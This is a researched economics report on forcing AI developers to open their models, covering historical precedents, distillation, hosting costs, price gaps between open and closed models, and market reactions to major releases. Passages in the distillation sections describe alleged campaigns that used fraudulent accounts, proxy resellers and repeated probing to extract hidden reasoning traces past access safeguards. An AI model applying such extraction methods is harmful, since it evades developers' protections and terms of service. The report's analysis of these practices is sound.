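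The gap in research between Celera's genes and public genes lasted for years after the restriction ended, so even a short period of private control may have long effects. Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with, although the two groups looked similar on the characteristics Williams could check. Some researchers may also have switched from a Celera gene to a public one, in which case the gap overstates how much research society lost. One possible reason Celera's contracts mattered when gene patents did not is that a patent holder has to disclose the invention publicly, whereas Celera controlled how people could use the data itself.

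### Wartime secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many of them for radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order halted the application and barred the inventor from publishing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared inventions and firms that had received secrecy orders with others that had not. The orders appear to have kept the technology out of public view, as the government intended. They also made it harder to sell products based on the inventions and reduced the later work that built on them. Affected firms moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after most of the orders had ended.

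The inventions were not typical, because officials chose the ones that mattered most to the war, and demand for some of them would have fallen in peacetime anyway. Most of the inventors also worked in one country under wartime discipline. Today, competent researchers in several countries might independently find an AI technique that a government tried to keep secret.

### Whether forced access discourages invention

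A company that expects to lose control of its inventions has less reason to pay for research. Merck called Brazil's licence for its HIV drug efavirenz an "expropriation of intellectual property" that would hurt patients who needed new treatments. But a company that loses protection may have to invent more to stay ahead of new competitors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, conclude that which effect is stronger cannot be determined from theory alone.

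Baten and colleagues studied what happened to German inventors whose American patents the United States had confiscated. An earlier version of their study, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (2015), used German patent records to compare fields in which American firms had taken licences with fields in which they had not. They found that German invention was 28% higher in the licensed fields. For individual firms the increase was 91%, according to a Cato Institute summary of the same title, but the starting point was only 0.46 patents a year for each firm in each field. More inventors also entered the licensed fields, and patenting rose most where there had been little competition before.

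Baten and colleagues think they may have underestimated the effect, because wartime demands had left the licensed fields in a worse position than others. But those fields might have recovered without licensing, which would make the estimate too high.

By 1930, German inventors had returned to their 1911 level of patenting in the United States. Moser and Voena counted 103 American patents by Germans in the licensed categories in 1911, 2 in 1919 and 103 in 1930. The German share of patents in those categories still fell from 67% in 1911 to 37% in 1930, because Americans were inventing much more.

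Bell's response to the 1956 decree was also mild. AT&T's research spending stayed at about 0.5% of revenue, and Bell Labs' staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. Bell built less on its own earlier patents, but this drop was less than a third as large as the increase in citations by other companies. It also concentrated more on telecommunications, the only business the decree still allowed. Watzinger and colleagues cite a study by Galasso and Schankerman, which found that large companies usually keep inventing after losing a patent in court, except when the patent is outside their main business. They then tend to move their research to a related field.

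Bell had unusual reasons to keep investing. Regulators let it earn a set return on its capital, so research was less risky for it than for most firms. It could also charge reasonable royalties on any patent published after the decree. Bell evidently cared about that income, because in 1955 it began to delay its pending patents so that they would be published after the cut-off date. When it lost its captive market in 1984, its patenting fell by 24%, though other companies more than made up for the loss.

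In nearly all of these cases, the order opened existing inventions. The owner had already paid for the research and could hope to keep its next invention. The studies therefore offer some reassurance about a single, exceptional order, but much less evidence about a permanent rule that opens every new invention as soon as it appears. An AI developer that had to release one old model would be in a position rather like Bell's. If it expected to have to release every new model immediately, it might not spend billions of dollars training the next one.

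### From patents to market power

Citations measure how much later inventors draw on a technology, so a 17% rise in them does not imply an equal fall in a monopolist's market share or prices. Western Electric kept its market after 1956 even as outsiders built many new products on Bell's patents. Patent counts can also miss successful copies, because an exact copy of an existing product is not a new invention. Much of what Cipla and other generic firms achieved by cutting the price of HIV treatment would not have appeared in such counts. The figures on equipment purchases after the Bell breakup are better evidence about market power, but few of the studies include comparable data.

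Most of the orders also concerned inventions already described in public patents. The licences removed a legal barrier, but users still had to learn how to make the product. AI developers rely on secrecy, so a government would have to make them hand over the weights. That could work much faster than the confiscation of German patents, because a company with enough chips can run a model as soon as it has the file. Like the American chemists, though, the company might still need methods that the original developer never wrote down if it wanted to train a better model. Celera's contracts and the wartime secrecy orders are closer to the AI case in one respect, because both restricted the information itself.

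The newcomers that benefited from Bell's patents could often start small, which a company hosting a leading AI model cannot. The patents that the 1956 decree opened also had an average of seven and a half years left to run, which gave other companies time to use them before they expired, whereas an AI model can be out of date within months. An order to release a model would therefore have to come very early to be worth much, or else cover the developer's future models too. These studies have not measured how a permanent rule of that kind would affect investment.

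## How open AI models are copied, paid for and run

So far no government has made the developer of a closed AI model publish its weights, and leaks have been rare. Anyone who wants an open model of similar quality usually has to train one.

### From published methods to a rival model

Developers start with what others have published. Moonshot's 2025 model, Kimi K2, largely followed a design that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had described for its V3 model. The chip maker Nvidia publishes training data and recipes as well as weights for some of its Nemotron models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models.

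Papers tend to leave out what engineers learn from failed training runs, so developers also hire people who have done the work elsewhere. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate in the United States and worked on language models with researchers at Google before he co-founded Moonshot.

The developer then needs chips for its own training. DeepSeek reported a computing cost of $5.576 million for the base model behind R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, and a later paper reported about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement-learning stage. Taboga compares these sums with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's base-model figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, so a newcomer with $6 million could not expect to repeat the result. Analysts have also questioned the company's claims.

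Chinese developers also face American limits on chip exports. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. If he is right, Moonshot may have relied heavily on restricted chips to develop Kimi K3.

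### What distillation can copy

A developer distils a teacher model by sending it many prompts and training a student model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also use the teacher to write practice tasks for the student or grade its attempts.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread in China from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Its report, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, says the method can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, or remove the need for advanced computing power.

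Long tasks are especially hard to copy because each step gives the student model another chance to depart from what the teacher would have done. An AI agent repairing a program may take a hundred steps as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. If the student departs with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one departure in a task of *T* steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*.

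| Steps in the task | Chance of a departure when ε = 1% | Chance of a departure when ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10% | about 1% |
| 100 | 63% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

When ε*T* is small, the formula gives roughly ε*T*. A student that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore attempt tasks about ten times as long at the same risk.

One departure can lead to more, because the student has learned only from situations the teacher got into. If the student deletes the wrong file, it may have no example of how to recover, since the teacher rarely made that mistake. In the worst case, every step from the first departure onwards is wasted. At ε = 1%, that would waste about half a step on average in a 10-step task and 37 steps in a 100-step task.

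Leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. In the process, the model gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Taboga argues that a second model trained on the finished model's answers does not learn this skill.

Developers of closed models can also hide the most useful training material. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A student model learns more from these traces than from the answers, so developers withhold them or show only a summary. This makes distillation more expensive but has little effect on ordinary customers.

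These obstacles may be smaller than they look. The formula gives the chance that the student leaves the teacher's path, but a different path may work just as well. A developer with enough chips can also give the student its own reinforcement learning after distillation. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, which provides feedback in situations that the teacher's own transcripts leave out. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek used its Claude models in this way.

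Hiding the traces has not fully worked either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory that made more than 12,000 test requests for hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Anthropic also reports that in its own research, distillation produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is also one of the few organisations able to run the experiment.

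Anthropic later said that, on early evidence, new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. According to anonymous sources cited in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Nobody has verified that account. If it is true, one company's defences do little to stop distillation while a competitor sells a comparable model. A monopolist would have no such competitor, so its defences would matter much more. But it would still have to show its model's answers to paying customers, some of whom could pass them on.

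### The 2026 allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the marking of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
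| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it says the laboratories got in through proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. It says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

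None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Moonshot has since denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. Taboga wrote in October that the company had neither confirmed nor denied that data of this kind went into Kimi K3.

Anthropic made much larger claims in September. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which it said had used them to train several versions of its Qwen models. It attributed more than 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had sent nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's.

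Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic had accused of similar conduct, did not reply to requests sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's commerce ministry had already rejected similar American accusations, and a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Later in September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

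The evidence about Kimi K3 itself is weaker. Kratsios said that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Other researchers replied that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). In tests by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. A model trained on Claude's answers would be expected to do this, but K3 could also have learned it from Claude conversations on the public internet.

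The companies making these accusations have not published the server logs or account records that would let outsiders check the claims. IBTimes UK describes the alleged conduct mainly as potential breaches of service agreements, and no court has found that any breach occurred.

Even if Anthropic's counts are accurate, they do not show how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. At 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would come to 3.4 billion tokens. Moonshot says it pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, over 4,000 times as many. Answers chosen to teach a difficult skill improve a model far more per token than ordinary web text, so the exchanges could still have mattered a great deal in post-training. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the exchanges, and only the laboratories have the means to do that.

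### Who pays, and why they might stop

Moonshot still had to pay for training, whatever it saved through distillation. A company that pays for an open model can also keep its next one closed. After Llama, Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API.

Chinese developers also mix open and closed releases. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Alibaba has a cloud business that benefits from AI, and Tencent and Xiaomi also have other businesses that benefit. Moonshot has no comparable business. Taboga cites reports that the company had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026 and was seeking a stock-market listing in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. An impressive open model helps attract customers and investors, but shareholders may later ask why the company gives away its main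 product.

Chinese authorities also support AI companies through state-guided investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers for computing power. Taboga warns against attributing any particular model's low price to subsidies alone, because outsiders cannot tell how much of it comes from public support, good engineering or a decision to accept losses.

American companies have mostly given away models that do not threaten their best products. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, which it designed to run on modest hardware, while keeping its flagship models closed. Google's Gemma models are also small. Nvidia has a different motive for releasing its Nemotron models, because it sells the chips that people use to run open models. Taboga compares these releases with how established software companies adopted open-source programs and made money from the services around them. The releases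 show that leading companies will give away useful models, though not necessarily ones as good as those they sell.

The most capable open models have tended to come from companies trying to catch up with the leaders. This makes the supply fragile, because a company that overtakes the leaders then has a reason to keep its next model closed. Several companies with different businesses pay for open models, which offers some protection because they are unlikely to all lose interest at once. But many of the strongest open models come from China, and the Chinese government could restrict all of those.

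### The hardware needed to run a large model

The cost of running an open model depends heavily on how much memory it needs. The table shows how many Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, are needed just to hold the weights.

| Model | Parameters | Chips at one byte per parameter | Chips at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gpt-oss model | 117 billion | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 5 | 3 |
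| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 8 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 20 | 10 |

A standard server holds eight of these chips and costs several hundred thousand dollars. One such server is the bare minimum for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, because the host also needs spare memory for every conversation in progress, and K3 can take in up to a million tokens at once. Storing each parameter in half a byte saves memory but can make the model less accurate.

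Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. This greatly reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

A server can generate tokens for many users at once, so hosting is much cheaper per token at scale. If a server able to run a large model rented for $25 an hour and gave each user 30 tokens a second, a lone user would get 108,000 tokens in an hour, at about $231 per million. If 100 people shared the server and each still got 30 tokens a second, the cost would fall to about $2.31 per million. Anyone may download the weights, but a company without enough work to keep a server busy will usually spend less by paying a host.

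K3 needs a lot of computing capacity, even for its size. In one widely used set of tests it generated about 130 million tokens, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models, so a host needs more capacity for each finished task. It was also slow, at about 33 tokens a second compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5 and 69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures in Taboga.

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and within days had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded what its servers could handle. Taboga takes this as direct evidence that a leading model is not a complete product without the means to serve it.

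The pause is weaker evidence about open models in general. According to The Insider, Moonshot had promised to release K3's full weights on 27 July, so other companies could not yet download the model and serve the customers Moonshot turned away when it stopped taking subscribers. The episode shows that one developer with limited access to chips could not meet a surge in demand. It does not show whether all the world's hosts together could replace a monopolist's service, which depends on how many chips the monopolist itself controls.

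Some open models are small enough to run on personal devices. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good home computer, and some Gemma models run on a phone. But a model that fits on a phone is unlikely to match the leader on the hardest tasks, so the open models that are easiest to run tend to put the least competitive pressure on it.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Outsiders usually measure the capability lag from the day a closed model becomes public, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. A company might finish a model in January, limit it to its own staff and a few approved customers, and put it on sale in May. If an open model matches it in September, the measured lag is four months but the true lag is eight. If ability doubles every four months, the true lag gives the developer a fourfold lead, while the measured lag implies a twofold one.

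Withholding a model also delays distillation, because a rival cannot collect answers from a model it cannot reach. Anthropic has not given the general public access to its Mythos models, which are especially strong at hacking. The company said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, and that all the campaigns it had found since February targeted models on general sale.

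A company can also sell a model and withhold part of what it can do. Claude Fable 5 gave the public Mythos-level abilities, but with limits. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how the model passes a request to the weaker Opus 4.8 when its filters link the request to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Anyone who triggers the filters while trying to distill Fable therefore trains their copy on the weaker model's answers. Approved customers get the full model, and tests of the public version would miss the advantage this gives them.

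These filters may be less effective than they seem, because general reasoning is useful in many fields. In Anthropic's own research, distilling a leading model brought the student model closer to dangerous biological and hacking abilities, even when the answers it was trained on contained little about either subject. A rival could copy general reasoning from the answers to permitted requests, then add its own specialist training. That takes extra time and computing power, so a restricted model can stay ahead for longer than a public one.

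A developer that withholds a model loses revenue because few people may use it, and competition increases that loss. A few days after Moonshot launched K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which moved to the top of a leading index of model performance. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve to release when a rival launches one, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. A monopolist with no rival close behind would have less reason to release its models quickly.

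## Prices, usage and share prices after open AI releases

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) measured the capability lag between open and closed models by comparing their test scores. For each week up to September 2025, they took the best closed model available and counted the weeks until an open model equalled its score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average lag fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025.

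These averages are shorter than the full lag because each week's count covers only the time left until an open model caught up. For example, if a closed model holds the top score for 10 weeks before a better closed model replaces it, and an open model matches it 20 weeks after its release, the weekly counts fall from 20 to about 10 and average about 15. The latest figure could also be too low if some closed models from early 2025 still had no open match in September. Across several tests, Nagle and Yue put the usual lag at three to six months, which fits the "several months" in the Singapore Consensus.

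The gap in scores also varies. On GPQA, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 10.5% on average. That gap was widest in April 2024, at 25.7%. On a coding test, the gap sometimes jumped to 30% when a closed developer released a new model, then shrank within months. A buyer who needs the newest coding ability therefore faces a larger-than-average gap.

Open models were still close behind closed ones in July 2026. According to Taboga, the best open model before Kimi K3 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which scored about five points below the best closed model on a widely used index of test results. At its launch, K3 ranked third on that index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and second to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. It did much worse in the British and American hacking tests that month, so how far open models lag in one ability can be a poor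 guide to how far they lag in another.

### How much less open models cost

Most of the data on prices and usage come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models from one account. It charges the sellers' own prices, plus a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter with their scores on the same index. They used a regression to estimate the price difference between open and closed models with the same score and some other features in common. When they also accounted for each model's age and developer, they estimated that open models were about 87% cheaper (the coefficient on openness is −2.00 for the logarithm of price, and e^(−2) is about 0.13). The other versions of the regression give 85% to 91%. In the 2026 journal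 version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again put the difference at about 90%.

Nagle and Yue compared the average prices customers paid, without adjusting for scores. In their weekly figures from May to September 2025, the open price was about 16% of the closed price, so closed models were about six times as expensive. Over the summer as a whole, open models averaged $0.23 per million tokens and closed models averaged $1.86, about eight times as much.

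Open models are cheaper mainly because anyone with enough chips can sell access to them. In 2025, sixteen companies on OpenRouter hosted DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. More sellers do little to lower a closed model's price if its developer sets the terms. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

Competition between hosts is not perfect either. Hosts often charge quite different prices for the same open model, and some are several times faster than others. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host whose price is 1% lower gets only about 1.1% more use. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, almost all would choose the cheapest. Some hosts can probably charge more than cost, so the pricing example's assumption that hosts bid the price down to $1 is only roughly true.

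Closed models cost eight times as much as open ones and score about 10% higher, but the sums are often small. At the average prices, a task that uses 100,000 tokens costs about 19 cents on a closed model and 2 cents on an open one, so the closed model easily pays for itself if it saves a programmer from one mistake. Heavy users have more reason to switch to open models. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, and a developer who estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

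### Who used open models in 2025

Despite their higher prices, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and about 96% of the revenue, according to Nagle and Yue. In one week of September, customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, which earned more than any other developer's open models.

A chart by Demirer and colleagues shows open models' share of tokens rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December, although they write in their introduction that it stayed below 30%. Nagle and Yue also used OpenRouter data, but their figure for the summer is much lower than 45%. The two teams may have treated free requests differently. Demirer and colleagues attribute the later fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a fast coding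 model, so closed developers won back customers partly by offering a cheap model.

In July 2025, customers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and test scores, according to Nagle and Yue's regressions. Switching costs are one likely reason.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had a cheaper open rival with a better score. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. Moving all use of such closed models to their open rivals would have saved between 57% and 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of about 71%. The figure depends on the test and on how Nagle and Yue chose between rivals. Applying the median to an estimated $35.1 billion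 market for models sold through APIs in 2025 gives a saving of $24.8 billion a year. With other assumptions, the estimate ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

This is better read as what customers will pay for qualities that tests leave out than as money they wasted. A model with a higher score may still be less reliable in a particular company's product. The calculation assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble other customers, that prices would not change, and that hosts had enough chips to serve several times as many requests. Customers could also have saved some of the money by switching to a newer closed model that was better and cheaper than the one they used.

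The people who did use open models saved far less in total. Nagle and Yue estimate that they saved $350 million to $1.23 billion a year compared with paying for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. But the estimate holds closed models' prices fixed, so it leaves out any discount that closed developers gave everyone because open models existed. In the pricing example, that discount was the copy's main benefit.

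### The shift in 2026

Usage on OpenRouter changed dramatically in the first half of 2026. Taboga's estimates cover closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models from the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

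The four companies' share barely changed in 2025. Over the next six months, their volume almost tripled, but the volume of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. Over the whole period, the four companies' volume rose nearly fortyfold while their share fell.

The 23% is not directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80%, which covers closed models from every developer. The other 77% in July 2026 includes closed models from smaller companies and open models from the four. The last row covers a single week that began four days after Moonshot launched K3, so some of the usage may come from customers who were just trying the new model.

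Token shares also exaggerate how much business the four companies lost. If their models still cost eight times as much per token as the rest, their 23% of tokens would account for about 70% of spending. If they cost only twice as much, it would be about 37%. Taboga does not report the average prices needed to calculate the actual share, but K3 cost much more than earlier open models, so the price ratio had probably fallen.

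OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market, handling roughly 1% of it or less by Nagle and Yue's estimate. It served a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure service processed in a single quarter of that year. Its customers are mostly app developers, often at start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. These customers chose a service that makes it easy to change models, so they are probably more willing to switch than a bank or a hospital. OpenRouter's figures leave out chatbot subscriptions, large companies' direct contracts with closed developers, and open models that people run on their own machines.

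Records from Azure suggest that established companies switch between models less. Demirer and colleagues report that in any month, more than half of the firms there used only one model, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. But the share of firms using several models rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025.

Closed developers' revenue grew quickly while open models were catching up. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' annual spending on generative AI through APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue use figures from the research group Epoch AI that put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $10 billion in May 2025 and $12 billion in July. Revenue might have grown faster without open models. These figures predate the shift of 2026, so they can't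 show its effect on revenue.

### Whether closed developers cut their prices

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, claims that every major open release "triggers measurable price reductions in closed-source competitors". Du does not report a direct test of this claim, which would compare the change in closed developers' prices after each open release with the change in prices of products the release did not threaten.

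The main statistical support is a search for a change in the price trend. Du collected list prices for dozens of models from 2020 to 2026 and tried many possible dates, checking whether separate trends before and after each date fitted the prices better than a single trend. The best fit was 1 May 2024, with a reported probability of 0.005 that so large a change would appear by chance. That figure would be right if Du had chosen the date in advance, but trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a large change much more likely to appear by chance, so the evidence is weaker than it seems. There were also only 16 prices from before the break, all for different models.

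Even if the break is real, it is hard to attribute to open models. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o the same month at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4. OpenAI must have developed GPT-4o before it could see how customers responded to V2. Du finds that better software and model design account for nearly all of the fall in costs, and falling costs can lower prices even without an open rival.

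Du's other evidence is the price of reasoning models, which cost 18.8 times as much as other models in the last quarter of 2024 and about half as much in the first quarter of 2025. The second figure uses only the price of DeepSeek R1, the new open model, so it does not show that any closed developer charged less. In the next quarter, for which Du uses the price of OpenAI's o3, the ratio rose to 23.4.

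OpenAI launched the reasoning model o3-mini eleven days after R1, at $1.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1. R1 may have influenced the price or the launch date, but eleven days is too short to develop a model. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens, five times the price of o1.

Closed developers seldom change the price of a model already on sale. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed prices changed in only 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models. Developers more often release a better model at the old price, as Anthropic did with successive versions of Claude Sonnet, or add a cheaper one to their range. Customers also gain from these releases. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, although the average price customers paid stayed fairly steady in 2025 because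 they kept moving to better models.

Open models probably contributed to that fall, since companies that host them offer some of the lowest prices. It is unknown how much less closed developers charge because of open models. Nagle and Yue think open models probably restrain the prices of closed ones, but they did not test this.

### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Investors reacted strongly to both DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, though the two models had very different prices. A fall in a company's share price suggests that investors expect lower profits, possibly because they think the company will have to charge less.

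| Model | Weights | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of running the index tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2025** | | | | |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | $0.55 | $2.19 | Not reported |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | $15.00 | $60.00 | Not reported |
| **July 2026** | | | | |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
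| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |

R1 cost about 96% less than o1-preview. K3 cost 40% to 50% less per token than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that the full set of tests cost only 29% less. The closed Grok 4.5 and the open GLM-5.2 were much cheaper than K3, though slightly less capable.

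Taboga compared how share prices moved around the two releases.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No figure | −35.1% |

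After R1's release, investors seem to have worried mainly that if developers could train a leading model for a few million dollars, they might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. That fear had not come true by 2026. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper models may even have encouraged people to use more computing power, though other things also changed that year.

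K3 was not evidence that training had suddenly become cheap, and the heaviest losses were at two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhipu had made the best open model until then, and MiniMax sold another. Taboga argues that both lost heavily because they depended on selling models, unlike Alibaba and Tencent. Futures contracts tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was publicly traded, fell by 5.0% and 1.8% respectively. These contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may have few buyers and sellers, so their prices are less reliable than share prices.

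If Taboga is right, a very good open model can hurt its open rivals more than the closed leaders. Zhipu and MiniMax might then find it harder to raise money for their next models. That would leave fewer companies able to fund open copies, even if the newest one was excellent.

The figures can't establish that the releases caused the losses. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip makers, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga didn't adjust for any of this. The January figures cover one trading day and the July figures two, and Taboga chose the dates partly from market commentary about when prices moved, which makes large falls more likely to appear. There are no January 2025 figures for MiniMax and Zhipu, so nobody can tell whether their shares would have fallen as much after R1 as they did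 after K3.

### Bond yields around open and closed releases

Björkegren looked for a wider economic effect in the bond market. A bond's yield is the annual return investors get at its current price. Long-term yields tend to rise when people expect faster economic growth or want to borrow more. Andrews and Farboodi had earlier found that American yields fell around the release of leading AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren repeated their analysis but added open models, covering 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025.

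Relative to its trend, the yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) between 15 trading days before a closed release and 15 trading days after it. Around open releases, it rose by 11 to 15 basis points. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the average change was close to zero. Yields on long-term corporate bonds showed much the same pattern.

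Open models are often less advanced than closed ones and more often come from China, but neither difference explained the result. One possible explanation is that open models lead more companies to invest in their own AI systems, which increases borrowing. Investors may also expect open models to produce faster growth or greater danger. Theory predicts that a higher risk of catastrophe would also raise yields, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to use the money.

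The fall around closed releases and the difference between the two groups are fairly robust. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some versions of the analysis it could be due to chance. The 47 windows overlap heavily because each lasts about six weeks and they all fall within around three years. Björkegren used a method that separates overlapping effects, but it still relies on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves bond yields. Even if AI caused the changes, they would show that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, which is little evidence of what anyone pays for a model.

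### If there were only one closed developer

All these figures come from a market with several closed developers. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point. When a closed developer offers more for the same price, it may be responding to an open model or to another closed one. The two causes are hard to separate. For example, Grok 4.5, a closed model, and K3, an open one, both put pressure on the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from below.

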